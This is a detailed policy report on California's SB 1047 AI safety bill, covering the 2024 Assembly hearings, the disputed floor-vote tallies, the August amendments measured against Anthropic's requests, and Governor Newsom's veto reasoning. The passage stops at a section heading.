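# SB 1047 in the California Assembly: the August 2024 amendments, the floor vote and the veto

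## What was SB 1047, and how did it pass the Legislature?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. The bill would have required companies that train such models to test whether they could cause a catastrophe, and to take precautions against one, before releasing them. Both houses of the Legislature had passed it by the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

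The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth movement Encode Justice sponsored the bill, meaning they proposed it and campaigned for it. Most of the organised opposition came from business and technology associations. The two sides disagreed mainly about timing. The sponsors wanted legal duties in place before any disaster, while their opponents thought it was too early to write rules for dangers that nobody had yet seen.

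### The bill as it stood in July 2024

Each California bill begins with an official summary called the Legislative Counsel's digest. *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the legislative database of the news organisation CalMatters, reproduces the digests of successive versions of the bill, including the version that reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July.

The bill's duties applied to developers of a "covered model", initially defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million to train. Encode Justice wrote to a Senate committee in the spring that no public model had yet reached that size. The duties were meant to prevent a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

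Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down fully and promptly, and had to have a written safety and security protocol setting out its plan for testing the model and preventing critical harm. After training, the developer could not put the model to commercial or public use, or release it or a derivative (a modified version), if there was an unreasonable risk that the model could cause or enable a critical harm. The July text required "reasonable assurance" that developers would not produce a model carrying such a risk. The August amendments replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", a more familiar term from negligence law.

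The bill did not require anyone to get the state's permission to train or release a model, as Wiener stressed in committee. The state would collect paperwork and sue where necessary. Each year the developer would have to certify its compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division. It would also have to report safety incidents to the division and, from 1 January 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. The division would review the certificates, publish summaries of its findings and charge fees. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, it would issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise the division.

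The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could bring a civil action over a list of "unlawful acts". Either could sue a developer that skipped its protocol, even if nobody had been hurt. In August, the Appropriations Committee reduced this power, known as pre-harm enforcement, among other changes.

A whistleblower section barred developers and their contractors and subcontractors from silencing or punishing an employee who went to either official. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the rules or that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This gave the state a source of information independent of the company's own certificate.

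Beyond its rules for developers, the bill required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model intended to do so. It also directed the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and for users who could not afford their own. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill but praised CalCompute in the same letter.

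### From the Senate to the suspense file

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The bill lost this near-unanimous support over the summer, for reasons already raised at its first Assembly hearing, before the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on 18 June. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

Wiener began by accepting the committee's amendments, then spent much of his time explaining what the bill would not cover. He said that it did not apply to startups and that the $100 million threshold would rise with inflation. It dealt with concrete risks, he said, and required developers to reduce them, since eliminating them was impossible. The large laboratories had already promised to do the kind of testing the bill called for, including at a summit in South Korea a few weeks earlier. Wiener argued that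 the promise should be put into law because, although today's managers may mean it, nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they will face.

Ari Kagan, speaking for Economic Security California Action, also argued that when commitments are voluntary, companies that keep them fall behind those that do not. Kagan said that waiting, as opponents advised, meant waiting for an AI equivalent of Chernobyl or Three Mile Island.

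The two opposing witnesses raised different objections. One spoke for a small San Diego company that forecasts local weather for farmers and wineries. The witness conceded that the bill would not cover the company's model, but feared its indirect effects. Small firms build on large models, so a firm could lose the model it relies on if someone else misused that model and the developer had to shut it down. This is a coherent worry about the shutdown requirement, though the witness did not estimate how often such shutdowns might happen.

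Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce criticized the bill's design, calling its thresholds arbitrary and its pre-training requirements impossible to meet. Daylami said that a shutdown might extend to uses of a model that were not dangerous, and that developers would be held responsible for misuse by others downstream. Daylami also objected that the committee's amendments had given the Frontier Model Division more power by letting it change the threshold. This last objection had some force, because a company could not know in 2024 which of its models the law would cover in 2028.

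The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group critical of the bill, told the committee that it would support an amended version. This visibly surprised the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat on the committee, then asked Wiener what harm there would be in waiting until the risks were better known. Wiener cited data privacy and social media, where lawmakers had waited until the damage was done. Neither example involves a catastrophe, so they are better evidence that legislatures tend to act late than that this danger was near. Irwin voted against the bill in August.

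Bauer-Kahan left liability to the Judiciary Committee, which took up the bill on 2 July. Kagan was still making the comparison with Chernobyl to lawmakers that month, LAist reported in *California's big AI regulation bill*. According to the same article, Wiener agreed with companies, including OpenAI, that wanted Congress to regulate instead, and said SB 1047 would probably not have existed had Congress acted.

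The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee, which reviews what a bill will cost the state. It puts costly bills on its suspense file and decides them all on a single day. Many fail there without a separate debate, and others pass only with changes the committee requires. The committee released SB 1047 from the file on 15 August, on condition of amendments that, among other things, abolished the Frontier Model Division. Gillmore (2024), in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate*, reported that day that the bill would go on to the Assembly floor.

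THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) gave 20 August as the date of the floor vote and 31 August as the last day the bill could pass, but the Assembly voted on 28 August.

### The floor vote of 28 August

By then, some members of Congress from Wiener's own party also opposed the bill. Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other House Democrats wrote to Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "more harmful than helpful". Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

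A senator's bill needs an Assembly member to present it on the Assembly floor, and Steve Bennett, a Democrat, presented SB 1047. The official record for that day, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), contains votes and procedure but no speeches. Its time stamps suggest how long the debate lasted. SB 1047 is the only item between 3:33 and 3:48 p.m., while earlier that afternoon members had passed nine bills in nineteen minutes.

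Devon Mathis, a Republican from Visalia, spoke in favour before the vote. "You have to put guardrails," he said, adding that the state had to make sure the companies would be "responsible players", according to the Los Angeles Times. Press coverage that day gave more space to the bill's opponents in Congress than to the sixteen Assembly members who voted no. Irwin's question in June is the clearest statement of doubt from any of the sixteen.

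The Assembly passed the bill, but three different tallies were reported. Press reports that evening gave the vote as 41 to 9, while Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. The Journal records 48 to 16, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), also lists 48 ayes.

Vote adds explain the first figure completely. When the Assembly votes, the presiding officer opens the roll, calls on members a few times to vote, and closes it. Members who missed the moment may have their votes recorded later the same day, provided that nobody objects and the result stays the same. The Journal prints these late votes together at the end of the session. For SB 1047 there are fourteen:

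- Ayes: Alvarez, Bauer-Kahan, Bryan, Calderon, Maienschein, McKinnor and Wicks.
- Noes: Bains, Irwin, Low, McCarty, Jim Patterson, Petrie-Norris and Luz Rivas.

Subtracting seven votes from each side of the 48 to 16 tally gives 41 to 9. Other bills confirm this method. In the CalMatters transcript of the same session, the presiding officer announces 59 ayes on AB 2373, a bill about mobile homes. The Journal lists eighteen vote adds for that bill, bringing the total to 77, the number of members who voted on the day's unanimous bills.

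Wiener's figure is harder to explain. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from his office, describes a "bipartisan 49-15 vote", but the official tally is 48 to 16. Both counts total 64, so they differ by one member counted on the other side. Members can switch sides after the roll closes, but clerks print such switches under the heading "Vote Changes", as they did that day for SB 1418, SB 729, SB 450 and SB 227. They printed none for SB 1047. The simplest explanation is a mistake by the press office, though nothing proves it.

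The Journal prints names without parties. With party labels added, and the late votes kept apart, the count looks like this:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aye while the roll was open | 39 | 2 | 41 |
| Aye added later | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| No while the roll was open | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| No added later | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| No vote on the bill | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The Assembly has 80 seats, and an ordinary bill needs 41 ayes, a majority of all seats, regardless of how many members are present. SB 1047 had exactly 41 when the roll closed, including two Republicans, Mathis and Marie Waldron. That was a narrower margin than the 48 to 16 tally suggests, but the bill did not necessarily come close to failing, because seven more Democrats were willing to vote for it and its managers had ways to wait for them. One was a "call of the Assembly", which holds a vote open while the sergeant at arms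 brings in absent members, and which was moved on two other bills that afternoon.

Avelino Valencia was the only Democrat to vote against SB 1047 while the roll was open. The other six Democrats who voted no added their votes after it had passed. Some of them may have been out of the room, but Jasmeet Bains and Evan Low voted on time on the bills just before and just after SB 1047. So did the Republican Jim Patterson, and so did Isaac Bryan, who added a late aye. Either a short absence or a decision to wait for the result would explain this pattern.

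Thirteen members did not vote on SB 1047 but voted on the bills immediately before and after it. The Democrats were Tasha Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Corey Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, who was presiding at the time, Sharon Quirk-Silva, Freddie Rodriguez and Carlos Villapudua. The Republicans were Phillip Chen, Megan Dahle, Bill Essayli, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey. Since all thirteen voted on those other bills and could have asked to add a vote on SB 1047 that evening, most of them probably abstained on purpose. A bill needs 41 ayes to pass, so an abstention hurts it as much as a no vote, but is less conspicuous on the member's record.

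Of the 60 Democrats who voted that day, 14 withheld their support from SB 1047, although it came from a Democratic senator, Scott Wiener. The Democrats were divided over the duties that the bill placed on developers of the largest models, not over Wiener himself or rules for AI in general. In the hour before the vote, the Assembly had passed two other Wiener bills, SB 957 and SB 966, without a single no vote. The same afternoon it approved SB 892, on the state's purchases of AI services, by 75 to 0, and SB 942, on labelling and detecting AI-generated content, by 73 to 0.

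Wiener's office issued a press release calling the bill a "light touch" measure that turned the companies' own promises into law. It quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, in support. The release also used the word "bipartisan", which was accurate but generous, since two of the seventeen Republicans who voted that day supported the bill.

### The Senate agrees

Because the Assembly had amended the bill, it had to return to the Senate, where it began, for concurrence, a vote on whether to accept the Assembly's changes. Senators could accept or reject the amended text but not revise it. They accepted it on 29 August, by 30 votes to 9 according to Wikipedia.

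If that count is right, the bill lost two ayes and gained eight noes in the Senate between May and August, even though the amendments had softened it. The change did not put the bill at risk, because it needed only 21 votes in the 40-seat Senate. The bill then went to Newsom, who had until 30 September to sign or veto it.

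## What did the August 2024 amendments change, and how much of Anthropic's request did they meet?

Many of the amendments that got SB 1047 off the suspense file in August responded to a letter from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI assistant Claude. In the letter, sent on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic opposed the bill as written but listed changes that would win its support.

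### Anthropic's case for deterrence

In the letter, Anthropic (2024) agreed with the bill's sponsors about the danger. It thought AI systems would probably soon be able to help with large cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that companies lacked enough incentive to manage such risks on their own. It also thought the bill's central requirement, to write and follow a safety and security protocol, was a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. Anthropic already had a similar plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and had applied it to two product launches.

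Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. Its leaders had spent months drafting their policy, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. Because so little was known about what works, the company saw a substantial risk that state agencies, which had never built such models, would be wrong about how to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic therefore proposed to rely on deterrence. Developers of models costing more than $100 million would have to publish a protocol, but each would decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the protocol's quality. If the protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability,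 even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic defended that last point by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent such use. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic was accepting more responsibility for developers than the California Chamber of Commerce, which had objected in June to holding them responsible for what others did with their models.

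The proposal's weakness is that it works only if developers fear being sued. Anthropic expected it to appeal to sceptics, who could decline to take precautions "at their own peril", but much of the risk would fall on other people. Compensation does not undo mass casualties, and a company might be unable to pay it. Anthropic also had a stake, as one of the few companies the bill was likely to cover.

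The company promised to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes Anthropic requested. If the Legislature made only some of them, Anthropic said it "may or may not" support the bill.

### The requests and the amended text

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The committee passed the bill 11 to 3 on 15 August. The amended text followed on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August, as the bill history on FastDemocracy shows.

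Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the changes in detail, but Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so relying on the texts themselves is safer. The table below compares the 3 July version, as posted on the bill-tracking site LegiScan, with the enrolled bill, the final version that went to the governor, as given in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

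| Subject | Text before August | Anthropic's request | Amended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, with no need to show harm | Before harm, act only over missing, ignored or misdescribed protocols and imminent catastrophic risks | Met: same amounts, but only for violations that cause death, injury, property harm or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety |
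| Injunctions | Only if the model has caused harm or poses an imminent risk | The same limits as for penalties | Refused: available for any violation |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Let companies decide the content of their protocols | Partly met: "reasonable care", but the bill still lists what a protocol must contain |
| Quality of the protocol | Only a topic for model jury instructions | A factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Met: one of the factors relevant to reasonable care |
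| Frontier Model Division | New office under a five-member board | Abolish it and let the Government Operations Agency raise the size threshold | Partly met: abolished, but the agency also issues guidance and binding audit rules, which a nine-member board must approve |
| Publication of protocols | Copy to the division, with no duty to publish | Publish a redacted version instead | Met: redacted version public, full version open to the Attorney General |
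| Perjury | Annual certificate under penalty of perjury | Remove | Met: replaced by a signed statement |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost | $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| Uniform pricing | Developers and computing providers must publish uniform prices | Remove | Met: removed |
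| Customer checks | Computing providers must identify large customers and their purpose | Remove | Refused: kept |
| Whistleblowers | Protects reports of violations or of any dangerous AI model; contractors need their own reporting channels | Protect only reports of false statements or protocol breaches; leave out contractors | Partly met: contractors can use the developer's channel, but the range of protected reports stays as it was |
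| Deletion of model weights | A court may order it after harm or imminent risk | Allow a few copies in secure storage | Partly met: no longer mentioned, but not ruled out |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | Refused: 72 hours |

By this count, the Legislature met five of the thirteen requests, partly met five and refused three, but the first two rows matter most.

### Penalties and court orders

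The amendments limited civil penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a company that published no protocol. Under the amended bill, even that company would owe no penalty based on training costs until its violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

However, the harm could be a single injury or some property damage rather than a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely, mistakenly tied fines to critical harm in *Guide to SB 1047*. A few penalties required no harm at all. A developer could owe one under the Labor Code for retaliating against a whistleblower, and a computing provider that skipped its customer checks could owe up to $50,000 for a first violation.

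By contrast, the August amendments loosened the limits on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The July bill allowed them only against a model that had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk, and the August text dropped that condition. Calvin called this a simplification and pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. That general rule might well have restrained the courts, but the Attorney General could now seek an order that the July text would have ruled out.

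The enrolled bill let the Attorney General sue over any violation, but the amendments changed the available remedy. Some of the press missed this. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The Labor Commissioner lost the power to sue but could still receive whistleblowers' reports.

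### The division's successors and the audits

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave three of its tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. The agency would update the computing threshold every year, issue safety guidance and regulate audits. Anthropic had wanted the agency to raise the threshold but never lower it, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. The enrolled bill allowed the agency to raise or lower it.

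The Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance, grew from five members to nine. The governor would appoint five, including experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two members.

The amendments made the audit rules stricter by letting the agency issue regulations that bind auditors, where the July version had only let the division offer them guidance. They also moved the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026, which Calvin's overview does not mention. Because the agency had until January 2027 to issue its regulations, developers might have had to complete a first audit before knowing the rules for it. Anthropic had not asked for any changes on audits in July, but by late August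 audits were among its main concerns.

The amendments seem to have been drafted in haste. The clause on penalties for auditors cites the paragraph that requires developers to publish their audit reports, but it was evidently meant to cite the next one, which forbids auditors to misrepresent their findings. The error might have mattered little, since another part of the clause covers auditors who intentionally break the rules. Calvin overstated the bill's terms in saying that CalCompute was moving to the University of California. The enrolled bill required only "reasonable efforts" to place it there, and made the whole plan depend on future funding.

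### Smaller requests

Anthropic had complained that developers could not describe every test in reproducible detail before a training run that might last months. The amended bill required a testing procedure before training and a record of the specific tests and results before release. The record still had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Anthropic had also noted that the July text required an assessment before any "use" of a model, which might have prevented outside testers from using the model to make that assessment. The amendments exempted use for training and reasonable evaluation. Anthropic also wanted to remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" from the definition of critical harm and to exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from it, but the amendments did neither. The closest the amended bill came was an exemption where its duties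 strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

### Two examples

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train a covered model and releases it in 2027 with a protocol much weaker than its competitors'. The model has harmed no one and poses no imminent threat.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could sue because the company's protocol gave no reasonable assurance of safety, and could seek a penalty of up to $20 million, or up to $60 million for a later violation. The court could not order the company to improve the protocol or withdraw the model, because there had been no harm. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could not sue or seek a penalty if the company had published its protocol, followed it and described it honestly.

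Under the amended text, the company would face no such penalty, but the Attorney General could ask a court to order the company to strengthen its protocol or withhold the model, and could recover legal costs. The state would have to show that the company had not taken reasonable care. One factor would be how its protocol compared with those of similar developers, which would be easier to judge because developers would now have to publish them.

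An order to repair a bad protocol may protect the public better than a fine, so the amendments did not necessarily weaken the bill. But a company that risks only an order and some legal fees has less reason to get its protocol right before the state sues.

A firm might spend $4 million on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, starting with an open model (one that anybody may download and modify) large enough to be covered. The bill's main threshold pairs $100 million with 10^26 operations, and at that rate $4 million buys 4 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a seventh of the 3 × 10^25 that would have made the firm a "developer" in July.

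So the firm was probably exempt already. It could have lost its exemption if computing became 7.5 times cheaper or if the division lowered the threshold. The amendments removed both risks by adding a $10 million minimum, which would rise with inflation and which the agency could not change.

Anthropic's threshold of 10% of a covered model's training cost would have exempted more firms than a $10 million threshold, because covered models cost over $100 million to train. For a $500 million model, Anthropic's threshold would have been $50 million.

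The new minimum may have reduced the duties of the company that released the open model. In the July version of the bill, any copy fine-tuned below the threshold counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had duties towards it. The amended definition of a fine-tuned derivative includes only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, it excludes the firm's $4 million version. This was probably a mistake, because Calvin presented the minimum as relief for people who fine-tune models, not for the original developers. The original developer would still have had to test for dangers from later modifications, and a harm that its model "materially enabled" could still count against it.

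### Which changes came from Anthropic?

The clearest signs of Anthropic's influence are details that appear in both its letter and the amended bill. Anthropic proposed the Government Operations Agency as the body to adjust the threshold, suggested the $10 million figure, and asked for redacted protocols to be made public. It also asked for the quality of a protocol to count in judging reasonable care. The July text included this idea only in jury instructions that the division would propose and the courts could ignore, while Anthropic's version put it into the law itself.

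Other critics shared some of Anthropic's aims. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected in June to the division's power over the threshold. Calvin said that complaints from startups as well as larger companies led to the end of uniform pricing, and that concern for open models led to the $10 million minimum.

Wiener had also planned changes before Anthropic made its request. The Assembly's June analysis of the bill for the Privacy Committee recorded promises of further amendments on enforcement, whistleblowers, CalCompute and the board. The July text already included rewritten enforcement and whistleblower sections, so those promises are not evidence that the August changes would have happened without Anthropic's request.

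The new wording on shutdowns addressed a different complaint. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. The July definition of a full shutdown included "a covered model", without specifying whose copy. The amended definition covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, and developers were required to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A firm running its own downloaded copy no longer had to worry that the developer would shut it down. The small weather company that testified in June would have had this protection only if it used such a copy rather than a model on the developer's servers.

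Lofgren's more fundamental objections were that the science of testing models was too immature to support legal duties, that liability for misuse would discourage companies from releasing open models, and that the bill neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. She wanted the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study, so changes to its wording could not satisfy her.

### The verdicts

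In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, the day before the last floor amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain of this.

Anthropic thought the bill's main benefit was that it would make developers adopt safety and security protocols and be honest about them. Some companies still had none, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. Anthropic also expected companies to do research on reducing risk, because their liability would be tied to the quality of their protocols.

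Anthropic's remaining doubts were mostly about enforcement before harm. It feared that the agency's guidance, the binding audit rules and the duty of reasonable care might together recreate the prescriptive system it had opposed. It also wrote that the Attorney General "retains" broad power to seek injunctions before any harm, although the July text had not given that power. It still complained about the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules. It thought the resulting burdens would probably be manageable if the state applied the law with restraint.

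Anthropic was harsher about the bill in 2025. When it endorsed the successor bill, SB 53, it complained of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates", though it had told Newsom in August 2024 that the details of a protocol were up to the company.

Russell Wald of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. His criticism is too dismissive of the new rules on fine-tuning and shutdowns, but those rules mainly protected people who modify or use open models. Before releasing an open model, a company still had to take care that others could not use it to cause a catastrophe.

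Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) also made that a central objection in their letter of 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly. Both were among the eight House Democrats who had already written to Newsom. They acknowledged that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity", and praised the new public reporting in particular. They also supported CalCompute, as well as the whistleblower protections, which Anthropic considered too broad. But they asked the Legislature not to pass the bill.

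They argued that it would push developers towards closed models without stopping dangerous ones, because people elsewhere could release open models that Californians would download. To prevent biological or chemical attacks, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They had a point about downloads, since one state can do little about a model released beyond the reach of its courts. But the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company was based, so a company could not have escaped the law just by moving out of California.

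Lofgren and Eshoo wanted California to leave the subject to Congress. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but told Newsom that serious misuse could be as little as one to three years away and that it did not expect Congress to act in time.

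## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill, and do his reasons fit the amended text?

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* shows that SB 1047 went to Newsom on 9 September. The law firm Pillsbury counted it among 38 AI bills that the Legislature sent him that session. He vetoed it on 29 September. In his letter to the Senate, he mainly objected that the bill selected AI models by their size instead of the danger they posed. That objection partly fits the amended text, and evidence from 2026 has strengthened it. His objections about how people use AI systems fit less well.

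### The lobbying

On 21 August, before the final votes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that AI was so important to national security and American competitiveness that the federal government should regulate the largest models, without "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, but expected "an uphill fight" to pass one. The Los Angeles Times reported both statements. Nancy Pelosi and the other California Democrats in Congress who asked for a veto also pointed to work under way in Washington, and feared that the bill would damage the state's AI industry.

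The California Chamber of Commerce shared that fear, saying in a statement welcoming the veto that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". It said future rules should follow national standards and draw on computer scientists' advice about what is feasible. It also wanted the state to enforce existing laws better, since they already prohibit many of the worst uses of AI.

Supporters of the bill doubted that companies would control the risks on their own. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the most cited AI researchers, told reporters in the week of the Assembly vote that the companies were "locked in their race for market share" and should not "grade their own homework". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, because governments regulate other potentially dangerous products.

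In September, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures signed a letter asking Newsom to stand up for everyone, "not just for a few Silicon Valley giants". The same month, Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging him to "veto the chains that hold us down". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reports both.

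Newsom gave few clues about his decision. At Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, he said the bill had "created its own weather system" and that he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Those calls were private, so the public campaign may reveal little about what persuaded him.

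### Size as the trigger

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) contrasted regulating models by the cost and amount of computation needed to develop them with evaluating "the system's actual risks". He warned that "smaller, specialized models" could be as dangerous as large ones, or more so.

The amended bill first used size to determine which models developers had to assess, then used the risk that remained after safeguards to determine whether developers could release them.

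*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly recommends that regulators use the amount of computation to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use what they find to help choose the precautions. SB 1047 made more depend on size, requiring a shutdown capability, a written protocol and a yearly audit for any covered model, however harmless.

Newsom was right that the bill would miss dangerous small models. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum cost. The bill's safety duties would not have applied to a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train. Only the whistleblower section applied more broadly, protecting employees who reported a danger from any AI model if they worked for a company that had developed a covered model or for one of its contractors.

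However, this is a reason to widen the bill, which Newsom showed no interest in doing. To catch every dangerous small model, the state would have to make many more developers test their models, including the startups the threshold was meant to spare. In the same passage, Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public.

Senator Scott Wiener summarised the governor's criticism as "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The two complaints are compatible, since a law can be too strict with harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones. But Newsom did not explain how the state would identify the dangerous ones.

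### What the models of 2026 add

Before 2026, one of the main worries about computing thresholds was that they would cover too many models. The research organisation Epoch AI considers computation a useful proxy for a model's abilities, but it has projected that a fixed threshold would cover many models unless regulators raised it over time.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence of the opposite problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Many took considerably fewer, and the figure covers all stages of training, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic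 compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

SB 1047 fixed its threshold at 10^26 operations until January 2027. If Newsom had signed it, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would therefore not have been covered models.

Lowering the computing threshold in 2027 might not have extended the bill to smaller models, because the bill also set a minimum training cost of $100 million, which only the Legislature could have lowered. At the bill's implied price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would cost $50 million, and less if computing became cheaper, so the agency could not have covered it at any computing threshold.

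Kaplan's disclosure is limited evidence against the bill. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26 operations. If so, the company would have had to meet the bill's full requirements for those models, and its employees could have reported dangers in the smaller ones under the whistleblower section. The disclosure also covers only one company and does not show that any model below the threshold could cause a critical harm.

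These are general-purpose systems from a leading developer that learned to do more with less computation, not the small, specialised models Newsom had in mind. They support his demand that regulation "keep pace with the technology" better than they support his warning about small models.

Replacing the threshold with something better is also difficult. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan objected that this measure leaves out everything a model learns later. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

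Anthropic would rather test finished models, alongside other checks, and give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. This is closer to judging "actual risks", as Newsom wanted, but far more intrusive than counting operations.

### Deployment and "basic functions"

Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in risky settings, helped make important decisions or handled sensitive data. The final text indeed contains no test for any of these.

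Those criteria suit harms such as an unfair loan refusal or a leak of medical records better than they suit the bill's critical harms. A public chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon without being deployed in a high-risk environment or using sensitive data. The bill's duties also began before training, when a developer may not know how customers will use the model. A test based on deployment could have exempted some of the cases that most worried the bill's supporters.

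Newsom said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the duties applied to the model as a whole. If an email company used a covered model to summarise messages, the model's developer would not have had to run a separate safety test for summaries. The email company would have had no duties as a developer unless it fine-tuned the model above the bill's thresholds.

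Newsom had a stronger point about large models that turn out to be harmless, because their developers would still have faced the same paperwork and audit requirements.

An earlier version of the bill had included a "limited duty exemption", which let these developers avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. CalChamber complained that the exemption was unusable because developers had to make this judgement before training the model, when there was nothing to test.

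The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that this was confusing, but removed the exemption altogether. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it reasoned that the bill treated all models above the threshold as inherently risky, so exempting some made little sense. Letting developers claim the exemption after testing would have answered CalChamber's complaint and weakened Newsom's.

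### A "false sense of security"

Newsom feared that a law covering only the largest models would lead the public to think AI was under control. He gave no evidence for this prediction, and opponents could make the same one about almost any law that deals with only part of a problem.

The amended bill did require some candour from developers. Their annual statements had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not prevent a critical harm. Only the Attorney General was certain to see those statements, but developers also had to publish redacted audit reports, and auditors had to list any violations they found.

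Voluntary promises can also give the public false confidence, and leaving them unenforceable does not obviously reduce that risk. Wiener said that the veto left companies facing "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

### The demand for evidence

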